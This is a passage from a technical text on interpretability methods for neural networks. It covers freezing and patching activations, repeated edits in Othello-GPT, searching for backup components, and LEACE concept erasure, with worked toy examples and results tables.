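The procedure so far has used clean values, but the frozen values could also come from the source run, an average over many prompts or an optimisation. The table shows the result of freezing both components of the toy network's layer 2 at each kind of value. The average is over equal numbers of +1 and −1 inputs.

| Origin of frozen values | c | g | y without the edit (h = +1) | y with the edit (h = −1) | Difference |
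|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| Source run | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

When later components are frozen at their values from the source run, the edited network outputs −1, as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. But most of the change comes from the frozen values. The user component's source value already encodes s = −1, so the output drops from +1 to −0.4 without any edit to h. If the frozen components supply everything the output depends on, the model gives the source answer whatever the early site contains. Freezing components at their clean values instead biases the result toward the old answer.

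The controlled direct effect is the difference between two frozen runs, one with the edit and one without. Because both runs are frozen, the comparison removes the part of the change that freezing causes. Ahmad and colleagues use the same safeguard when they measure later components. They run both passes with the upstream neurons at the same dose, so the dose's own effect on the score cancels. In the toy network, the controlled direct effect is 0.6 in every row because the output is linear in h. In a real network, it can depend on the frozen values.

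Setting an activation to its average over many prompts removes the information that varies between them and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues preferred the average to zero, which is arbitrary and gave them noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average as a baseline. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated.

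Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can harm performance. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert information, which they call spoofing. Inserted information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may contradict what the other components have computed. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a component's output with the single constant a that minimises

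E[loss(output with the component set to a, original output)]

where E is the average over prompts for the task. They find it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, so they attribute any excess loss to spoofing.

Li and Janson compared methods on GPT-2 Small's name task. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant caused 11% of the loss from zeroing, 33% of the loss from averaging, 18% of the loss from using a random prompt's value, and 89% of the loss from using the value from the same sentence with different names. Values from such matched prompts cause little contradiction, but Li and Janson note that these values depend on the input and can therefore leak information about it.

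The optimal constant suits the purpose Li and Janson designed it for, measuring how much a model loses without a component, but it suits freezing less well. They optimise it with the rest of the network intact, so it may no longer be the best constant once an earlier site has been edited, and it may be a value that no natural input could produce. More importantly, a constant removes both what the component was contributing and its response to the edit. Clean values remove only the response, so they remain the best choice for blocking compensation, as long as the frozen set excludes the components that use the variable.

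### An edited early state beside old later ones

Clean values also create a mismatch, because the later components computed them from the value that the edit replaced. In the Colosseum example, suppose the experimenter swaps in the Louvre at an early layer and freezes half of the heads that move the landmark's location to the end of the sentence. The free heads then carry information about France, while the frozen ones carry information about Italy. The next MLP receives both, a combination that a sentence about one landmark would not normally produce. Li and Janson warn that such contradictions can make later activations incoherent, since training never shaped the model's response to them. Lieberum and colleagues list mixing activations from two prompts as one possible reason their direct and total effects disagreed.

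How much can go wrong depends on which components are left unfrozen. If every later head and MLP is frozen, along with the final normalisation's divisor, the mixed state passes only through a linear map to the logits, so no later component can react to the contradiction. The edited run is then unnecessary, because multiplying the change in the early site's output by the output weights gives the same answer. Lieberum and colleagues calculated direct contributions this way for all of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs, using ordinary runs, and found that 45 of them accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

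That version is safe but measures only the direct route to the logits. To preserve the variable's other effects, the experimenter must leave some later components free, and those components read the mixed state. (A looser constraint is to clamp later units to the range they take on natural inputs, which can also serve as a test of whether an edit worked through the model's usual mechanism.)

### Interaction effects

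Even when freezing doesn't create incoherent states, the measured effect depends on the values at which the rest of the network is frozen. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary activation patching has the same problem and measures its size.

Their derivation divides what reaches a point in the residual stream into two parts: the output m of the component under study, and everything that bypasses it, b. On the source prompt these are m′ and b′. The score is some function Φ of the two. An experimenter can put the source value into the clean run or restore the clean value in the source run:

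effect in the clean run = Φ(b, m) − Φ(b, m′)

effect in the source run = Φ(b′, m) − Φ(b′, m′)

Both change the component in the same way, but the rest of the network is in a different state. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

interaction = Φ(b, m) − Φ(b, m′) − Φ(b′, m) + Φ(b′, m′)

So the usual measurement in the clean run equals the effect in the source run plus the interaction. Replacing b with the frozen components in the same four-term expression gives the difference between the direct effect measured at clean values and at source values.

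Two simple functions illustrate the sign of the interaction when b and m are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the source run. If the score is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the component's effect is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the source run, so the interaction is +1. If either input is enough to make the score 1, the effect is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the source run, so the interaction is −1. A spare copy would therefore produce a negative interaction.

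For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals

δₘᵀ H̄ δ_b

where δₘ and δ_b are the changes in the component and its bypass between the two prompts, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score over the region between them. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network is linear there, and it is limited by the size of the two changes. They checked this on six heads in GPT-2 Small by moving each head's activation gradually from its clean value to its source value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

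On 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task, with unrelated names in the source prompts, the interactions were often as large as the effects. The figures are changes in the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's), and a positive effect means the head helps.

| Head | Role | Effect in clean run | Effect in source run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +0.294 | +2.575 | −2.281 |
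| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | +1.085 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | +1.082 | +0.020 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads by its effect in the source run but twelfth by its effect in the clean run. Head 9.6 appears to harm the answer in the clean run. Measuring in the source run corrects both cases but misses other heads. For example, head 5.5 has almost no effect in the source run because it helps detect a repeated name, and the source prompt has none.

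Negative interactions are a poor detector of backup compensation in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own data, although the researchers describe them as a sign of it. Four backup heads that behave like name movers have negative interactions. If these heads stood in for the name movers, their effects should grow once the name movers are gone, but for three of the four the effect barely changed. Two other backup heads did respond strongly, and their interactions with the rest of the model were close to zero. A negative interaction shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, but it doesn't identify the components responsible.

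The results for groups of heads also show why the choice of what to hold fixed matters, since it can reverse the sign of an effect. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the circuit for this task. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when those 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 had already been replaced.

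Freezing every later component and the divisor would remove the interaction, because the remaining computation is linear. It would also remove the contribution of head 5.5, which reaches the output through other heads.

Choosing more similar prompts is a less drastic option. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of heads in the clean and source runs, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. When the prompts differed only in a singular or plural word, the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.996. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the source prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated ones. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. But similar prompts can hide whatever they share. Head 5.5 ranks second in the clean run when the source names are unrelated, but falls out of the top 26 when the names are swapped, because both prompts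 then contain a repeated name.

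## Repeating the edit at every later layer

An experimenter can repeat the edit after each layer, letting later components respond instead of freezing them. Anything a layer restores lasts only until the next edit. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers have since tried simpler edits on the same network or close copies of it.

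### The edit in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a model with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each token position. Each token is one move, such as A4 or H6. The model learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal play, and it never received a picture or description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

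To test whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got 3.4% wrong after layer 4 and 1.7% after layer 7.

The edit uses these nonlinear probes in reverse. Training a probe changes its weights to fit the activations, whereas the edit keeps the weights fixed and changes the activation x until the probe reports a target board B′, which differs from the real one by a single tile. Each step is

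x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's output, α is the step size, and L is a loss that is large when the probe gives the target board a low probability. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a partial game up to a chosen start layer.
2. Take gradient steps on the residual stream at the latest move until that layer's probe reports the target board.
3. Let the next layer compute from the edited stream.
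4. Edit the result with the next layer's probe, and continue in this way through the last layer.
5. Read the predicted moves.

The repetition is necessary because the edit touches only the latest move's position, so attention can fetch information about the original game from earlier moves at any later layer. (Editing every token position at one layer is another way to cut off this source.)

In an example in the appendix, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 to black at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe read the original colour again. They repeated the edit from there on, and the later layers eventually stopped restoring the old disc. One possible reason is that the last layers compute little about the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a similar eight-layer model and sorted its attention heads by the moves they attend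 to. Heads that attend to one player's moves accounted for about 87% of layer 6 but only 22% of layer 7.

Li and colleagues tested the edit on 1,000 boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it could not. For a target board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves on this list and any legal moves missing from it. The edit worked best when it started at layer 4, and so changed five layers. With this setup, the model averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without an edit, the averages against the same target boards were 2.68 and 2.59.

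These errors come in pairs, because the list has exactly N places and every illegal move on it displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the list was entirely correct for at least 94% of the natural boards, and an average of 0.06 means that it was for at least 97% of the unreachable ones. The count ignores probabilities, so a newly legal move counts as correct even if the model rates it far below the others. But Li and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from giving every legal move the same probability, and found a similar trend.

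The unreachable boards are the more informative half of the test. No game in training could have led to them, so the model can't have been recalling a similar position. The simplest explanation is that its later layers compute legal moves from whatever board is represented in the residual stream.

### Start layers and single-layer edits

Starting too early or too late made the edit less effective. Li and colleagues explain that the first layers don't yet represent the board reliably, so editing them does damage. If the edit covers only the deepest layers, the probes decode the new board, but too few layers remain to compute its legal moves. The main text gives layer 4 as the best starting layer, but an appendix gives layer 5, with an error of 0.22. Both layers are in the middle of the network.

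That appendix also reports a test of adding a penalty to the loss when the readings for the other 63 tiles change, to protect those tiles. The error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across nine penalty strengths, so the penalty didn't clearly help.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that single-layer edits in Othello help, but succeed less often than edits at several layers because information leaks in from the unedited earlier tokens. Li and colleagues had expected single-layer edits to be ineffective.

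Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a partial game and two possible next moves, ran the model on the game with the second move, and changed its activation to match the board after the first. They then checked whether the logits resembled those for the first move. Across 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers it seemed to have no effect on the predicted moves, although linear probes could decode the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

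In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin got good results from a single edit at layer 4 of another copy of OthelloGPT, trained on 5 million games. In one example, he flipped two discs by adding one vector for each. The model stopped predicting the moves that had become illegal and gave the newly legal ones about the same probability as the other legal moves. He had to tune the size of the vectors for the change to survive the remaining layers. Flipping the corner disc A1 in another game worked less well. The vector for A1 overlapped with the one for its neighbour B2, so both discs changed, and the model wrongly gave a legal move a low probability.

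Baldwin also replaced the whole residual stream at the latest move with an activation calculated from a different game's board. He ran about 28,000 tests and measured how much probability the model gave to illegal moves. The replacement worked best at layers 4 and 5. After earlier replacements, the model's representation of the board mostly reverted to the real game, while activations inserted later lacked other information the model needed to choose legal moves.

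Repeating the edit matters less when later layers use the edited variable to compute others. Baldwin added a vector at layer 1 that changed whose turn it was, and the following layers rebuilt the board from the other player's side. In his example, the predictions missed only a few of the right moves and included two wrong ones. The later layers evidently used the edited turn to compute the board, whereas they could recompute an edited disc from the original moves.

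The same difference between editing one layer and editing several appears outside Othello. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts in stories, used probe directions to raise a model's representation of happiness. An edit at one layer changed the probe readings there, but it faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged. When the edit was applied across a range of layers, it lasted through to the output.

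### Adding a vector at every layer

Linear probes had failed on Othello-GPT because Li and colleagues trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty. The model plays both sides, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it represents a disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99% accuracy by the middle of the network, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

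This makes the edit much simpler. To give a tile a new state, Nanda and colleagues add the probe's direction w for that state to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + αw

The scaling factor α sets the strength of the push. They scored the predictions in the same way as Li and colleagues and found the following average errors:

| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Gradient edit | Added vector |
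|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Edit a disc after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip made by the latest move | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

The last row shows the weakest result, with about 71% of the errors removed, compared with 96% for an ordinary flip. In this test, the researchers subtracted a direction for "this disc has just been flipped" instead of adding one for its new owner. The model may store the disc's current state separately, so removing the record of the flip doesn't fully undo it.

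Nanda and colleagues also varied which layers they edited, and the predictions changed properly only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that later layers may repair the edit, as in the Hydra effect, but their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) added vectors at every layer to change one or more tiles at once, again at the latest move. Errors were close to zero on 1,000 held-out positions. But for every test position, they tried every combination of ten strengths per tile, from 0.25 to 2.5, which means 1,000 attempts per board when changing three tiles. If the reported errors come from the best attempt on each board, they show that some combination of strengths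 works for each board, which is a weaker result than one combination working for all of them.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used a fixed factor of 5 at all eight layers. They caution in a footnote that this "may over-intervene" and that they did not fully optimise the factor. They trained models on mixtures of Othello and variants with other rules, then edited the board in one game with probes trained on another. These probes worked nearly as well as probes trained on the game being edited, which they take as evidence that the games share a board representation.

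Strong pushes make that conclusion less secure. For one variant, the directions from the two sets of probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, so a push along one moves the activation about two thirds as far along the other. If the push is much larger than a flip requires, two thirds of it may still be enough. A weaker push, close to the smallest that works with the matching probe, would better test whether the directions are interchangeable.

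### Setting a value and adding a push

A gradient edit and an added vector respond differently to what earlier edits have already achieved. For a linear probe, the edit that sets the reading to a target t is

r′ = r + ((t − r·w) / ‖w‖²) w

If the reading is already t, the bracket is zero and the edit does nothing. If a layer has restored part of the old value, the edit removes only that part. An added vector, by contrast, has the same size whether or not the effect of the previous addition is still present.

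The toy network shows the consequence. Its input is s = +1, its output is y = 0.3(h + c) + 0.7g, and the corrector c undoes 80% of any change to h. The user component g copies h before the correction. The experimenter can edit h after layer 1 and h + c after layer 2.

| Edit | h | h + c | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h to −1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.52 |
| Set h + c to −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Set both to −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
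| Add −2 at both places | −1 | −1.4 | −1.12 |

Setting both values gives exactly the output that the network produces on s = −1. Adding −2 twice overshoots, because the corrector leaves a fifth of the first push in place and the second push adds to it. The internal value of −1.4 and the output of −1.12 are both outside the network's natural range of −1 to +1.

Tuning the strength of the pushes can make the output right while the internal states are still wrong. Two pushes of −1.89 give the right output, −1, but they leave h at −0.89 and h + c at −1.26. Neither is a value the network has on any input. A single push at h can also produce the right output, but it needs a strength of 2.63 and takes h to −1.63. Repeating the edit therefore allows each push to be weaker, but it shifts more than one internal state.

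With more layers, the overshoot depends on how much each layer restores. If every layer undoes a fraction k of the accumulated change before the next push of size p, the change after n pushes is

p(1 − (1 − k)ⁿ) / k

After eight pushes, the total shift is 1.25p if k = 0.8, but 8p if the layers undo nothing. Repeated pushes therefore overshoot most where the layers compensate least, so a push strength that suits one variable may be far too large for another.

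The gradient edit is closer to setting a value, because its steps shrink as the probe assigns the target a higher probability. But it doesn't keep the activation within its natural range, and a nonlinear probe can give the same reading for many different activations.

Baldwin's least successful edit shows that making an edit stronger doesn't always help. He trained a model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board 80% of the time. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. Changing the model's representation of that corner at one layer had no lasting effect, so he added the edit vector at several layers. The model then ranked the new favourite move first, but still ranked the old one above the other legal moves. Larger vectors made the model give all moves similar probabilities, legal or not, because moving along the vector's direction also disturbed the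 model's representation of the board.

### Writing the output instead of the board

The main objection to repeated edits is that, if they continue through the last layer, they might produce the right moves without changing the board representation that the model computes with. A vector added to the final residual stream can raise or lower a move's score directly, without any layer using it in a computation.

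Setting both values in the toy network has this problem. No component reads h + c before the output, so the second edit directly supplies the missing 0.48 of the change. The result is exactly −1, but the experimenter learns nothing from the second edit about how the network uses s.

Chawla and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They trained it on ordinary Othello and on Iago, which has the same rules but scrambled names for the tiles. They then fitted a single rotation of the residual stream that turns activations from ordinary games into those from the matching Iago games. To test the rotation, they gave the model an ordinary game, applied the rotation at one layer, and scored the predictions against the legal Iago moves. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a uniform guess. Without the rotation, the model scored −2.9.

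At any of layers 1 to 7, the rotation brought the score close to 1, regardless of the game's length. At layer 8, the score was high for the first prediction but fell as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues explain that no layers remain after layer 8, so a rotation there can only relabel an output the model has already computed, which is enough at the start of a game but not later. They add that one rotation fitted to all layers matches the late ones less well, which may account for some of the decline.

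So a last-layer edit can produce correct predictions on some inputs without redirecting the computation. But renaming all the tiles is close to relabelling the outputs. Flipping a disc is different, because whether a flip on E6 makes some move legal depends on the other discs in the same line. Adding a fixed vector for E6 at the last layer shifts the logits by the same amounts in every game, apart from normalisation, so it could not give nearly error-free predictions on 1,000 different boards. This argument is stronger for the vectors of Nanda and colleagues than for the gradient edit, whose direction changes with the activation.

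The start-layer results are further evidence that output-writing alone is a poor explanation of the Othello results. Li and colleagues got poor results when they edited only the deepest layers, and the single-layer edits of Hazineh and colleagues had no effect at the last two layers but worked at the middle ones. Baldwin's late replacements also failed, but they are weaker evidence because they erased whatever the model had already computed about the next move. The late edits could still add to the effect of the earlier ones, as in the toy network, but an error count for the full edit doesn't measure how much.

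The objection is hardest to dismiss late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that after about move 30, Othello-GPT often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets all the tiles right. Hazineh and colleagues' single-layer edits also worked less well in late games, but pushing at every layer still gave an average error of only 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the early layers make a first guess with simple rules, and later layers refine it using the board. If so, the pushes at later layers matter because those layers use the edited board. But the error could be just as low if those pushes acted on the logits directly.

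### Stopping the edit early

Stopping the edits a few layers before the output helps distinguish between these explanations. In an eight-layer model, an experimenter might edit layers 4 to 6 and let layers 7 and 8 run normally. If the predictions are as good as with edits through layer 8, the late edits weren't needed. Single-layer edits in the middle of the network are the most extreme version of this control, and their success in early games is the best evidence that the later layers use the edited board.

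If the early-stopped edit fails, the result is harder to interpret. The late edits may have been writing the output, or the free layers may have restored the old board. Probes on the free layers can help by showing whether the edited disc has changed back. Probe readings within the edited range are much less useful because they mostly reflect the edit itself.

An edit can change a model's predictions as intended without much changing its representation of the board, so both are worth checking. Chawla and colleagues trained one model on ordinary Othello and on a variant that flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Adding a vector for the variant at layer 5 changed which rules the model followed, making it favour the variant's moves, but hardly changed how well later layers represented the variant's board.

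Stopping the edits early doesn't remove every direct route to the logits. A vector added at layer 6 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so part of it still reaches the logits unprocessed. A second run can measure the effect of that part by leaving every layer unedited and adding the sum of the earlier vectors to the final residual stream. No layer processes a change made there, so its effect is direct. In the toy network, changing h alone moves the output by 1.52, while making the same change only after layer 2 moves it by 0.6. The first edit must therefore have worked partly through components that take h as input.

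## Choosing a complete set of sites to edit

Repeating an edit at the latest token overwrites whatever attention brings in from earlier tokens, but those tokens still hold the old value. An alternative is to edit the earlier tokens too, so that later layers have nothing to restore the old value from, but it is hard to know whether a set of sites is complete.

### Complete cuts

A complete cut is a set of sites through which all information from the input to the output must pass. In a transformer, the residual stream at all token positions after any given layer is a complete cut, because later layers receive no other input.

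In the appendix to their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues base their definition of a representation on splitting the network into a first part that computes Z from the input and a second part that computes the output from Z alone. The split works only if Z is the residual stream after a layer has added its update, because the update by itself leaves out what the residual connection carries past the layer.

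Editing the latest token at several middle layers does not make a complete cut. If an experimenter edits that token after layers 4, 5 and 6 of an eight-layer model, attention in layer 7 can still read the earlier tokens, which hold information that has not passed through an edited site. After the last layer, the latest token's residual stream alone determines the next prediction. Editing the latest token at every layer through the last therefore includes a complete cut, but only after the last layer, where the edit can write the answer directly.

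Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Othello edit seems to conflict with their definition, because it changes one token at many layers instead of many tokens at one layer. They resolve this by treating it as an ensemble of edits, each changing part of a different complete cut. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers use to write and read the board. Edits at several layers may then be needed to control the board, even if one layer is enough to read it.

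This explains why repetition helps, but repeated partial edits still don't make a complete edit, because the earlier tokens stay unedited. Li and colleagues think editing all tokens at a single layer could also have a strong effect, but they say a method for doing this has yet to be invented.

In the toy network, u and h form a complete cut. The table shows the effect of setting one or both to −1 when the input is s = +1.

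| Edit | u | h | c | g | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| h only | +1 | −1 | +1.6 | −1 | −0.52 |
| u only | −1 | +1 | −1.6 | +1 | +0.52 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Editing both u and h before the corrector reads them keeps them equal, so the corrector writes zero. Every value in the last row matches a clean run on s = −1. Repeating the edit at h and h + c also covers a complete cut and gives the right output, but it leaves u at +1 and the corrector active.

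In a language model, attention can copy information from one token to others within a few layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to an entity's name, then restored this attention in one group of layers at a time. One or two layers of attention were enough for the surrounding tokens to store information that the model needed to copy the name later. An edit at the name's position would miss that information unless it was made in an early enough layer.

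Covering a complete cut also doesn't guarantee a good experiment. If the experimenter replaces the whole residual stream at every position with its values from a source run on a prompt of the same length, the rest of the computation is identical to the source run, so the output will change as predicted whatever the activations represent. Changing only the variable is more informative, but the next layer may then recompute its original value from other information at the same sites. In a model trained on Othello, for example, the token positions may hold a record of the moves as well as the board.

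### Redundancy and combinations of sites

Experimenters often don't know which sites hold copies of the information they want to edit. They usually search by changing one site at a time, which fails if any one copy is enough to produce the output. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this by dividing the connections in a network into three kinds of gate. They built each kind into a tiny transformer with two attention heads. The table shows the output with different heads active.

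| Active heads | AND gate | OR gate | Adder gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing heads one at a time misses those in an OR gate, and restoring them one at a time misses those in an AND gate, but either test finds those in an adder gate.

Testing every combination of sites would reveal any redundancy, but n sites have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations. That is 1,023 for ten sites and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Testing only pairs of heads would take 10,296 experiments but would still miss a variable with three copies, any one of which is enough on its own.

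Chen and colleagues instead run existing search methods in two directions, removal and restoration, and keep the same number of connections from each. They classify connections that only the removal search finds as parts of AND gates, those that only the restoration search finds as parts of OR gates, and those that both find as parts of adder gates. This adds little computation compared with testing combinations.

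They tried this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks, including the name task. Deleting the connections found by the combined search damaged performance more than deleting the same number found by removal alone. The combined search was also more consistent: with one search method and 1,000 connections on the name task, the sets found under different random seeds differed by about 90 fewer connections on average. Nearly all the components feeding an OR gate had the same function, as expected of spare copies.

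However, the method mislabels some adder connections as AND or OR connections if one of the two sets is much larger than the other. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. Suppose instead that a network's output is 1 when A and B are both active or C and D are both active. Removing any one component when all four are active leaves the output at 1, and restoring any one when none are active leaves it at 0. Testing one component at a time in both directions would therefore miss all four, even though the output depends only on them.

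### Testing again after a removal

A more targeted search removes the components already known to matter and then tests the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues introduce this method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. If S is the removed set, the score of another component u is

score(u) = E(removing u when S is already gone) − E(removing u alone)

where E measures the change in the logits. For each prompt it is the variance of the change across all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability each token had in the clean run. A high score means that the component matters more once S is gone.

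Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model cannot always identify a backup. While the primary component works, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one can have no effect. Removing all of S before testing a component tells them apart, and also reveals redundancy among more than two components. For example, if three components are interchangeable, ablating the third has an effect once the other two are removed. If S contains three of GPT-2 Small's heads, the method needs two reference runs and two runs for each of the other 141 heads, or 284 runs per batch of prompts.

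On the name task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads roughly tripled. Scoring heads after this removal ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Freezing the normalisation divisor raised the 94% to 98%. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

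The researchers also checked whether the highest-scoring heads were doing the repair. They removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their clean outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, although the random result varied widely.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks because Wang and colleagues originally identified these backups by ablating the name movers, so the benchmark favours methods that do the same. Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on several kinds of head, the scores correlated positively with measured repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

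The method has gaps as a way of choosing sites for a multi-site edit. The experimenter has to supply the first set of sites, and the experiments considered only attention heads, so any MLPs that compensate would remain unedited. Finding backups for the backups would require another round of testing. Backups found by removing components may also be irrelevant to edits that swap in a source value, such as Ahmad and colleagues' joint edits of two core neurons.

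### Erasing a variable at every layer

Another option is to erase the variable at every token position and layer without first searching for copies. Belrose and colleagues (2023) call this concept scrubbing in *LEACE*. At each layer, they apply least-squares concept erasure, which prevents any linear classifier from predicting the variable better than a constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a variable with two values, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, it reduces to

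r(x) = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the two average activations and μ is the overall average. The eraser moves x only along d, but it uses correlations with other directions to decide how far.

Suppose the variable s is +1 or −1 equally often, and n is unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 1. One activation holds s + n and another holds n. Deleting the first activation removes both s and its copy of n, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts the second activation from the first to recover s, then removes only s from the first. Both activations then equal n, and the mean squared change is 1.

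All token positions at one layer already form a complete cut, so a perfect erasure there would be enough. But LEACE removes only linearly readable information. For example, an activation might be 0 for nouns and, with equal probability, +1 or −1 for verbs. Both classes average 0, so LEACE doesn't change the activation, but a later MLP can compute its absolute value and distinguish nouns from verbs. Erasing again at the next layer removes information that has become linearly readable in between.

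The experimenter fits the erasers in sequence:

1. Fit an eraser to the first layer's activations and apply it.
2. Run the next layer on the erased activations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting all the erasers on clean activations could leave information behind, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce. For example, a backup component might write the variable in a new direction only when the usual signal is missing. An eraser fitted on the clean run would miss this copy because it doesn't appear there, while one fitted on a run with the earlier erasures applied would remove it.

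Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and measured the loss on another four million, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
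| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

They interpret the results as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. An older eraser that ignores correlations between activations raised the loss even more in every model, to 3.24 for LLaMA 7B, so using it alone would have overstated this reliance.

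LEACE probably overstates it too. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to make predictions from those frequencies. The random control doesn't rule out wider damage, because it removes the same number of dimensions but not necessarily the same amount of activity. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a stricter control for the language model BERT, in which the random erasures matched LEACE in energy. Erasing negation at layer 11 shrank the distance between minimally different sentences by about 10%, while the matched random erasure shrank it by 0.1%.

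Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11, and they suggest that the information's causal effect is concentrated there. A similar pattern would appear if later layers rebuilt what an early erasure removed, and single-layer erasures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Later tests of erasure

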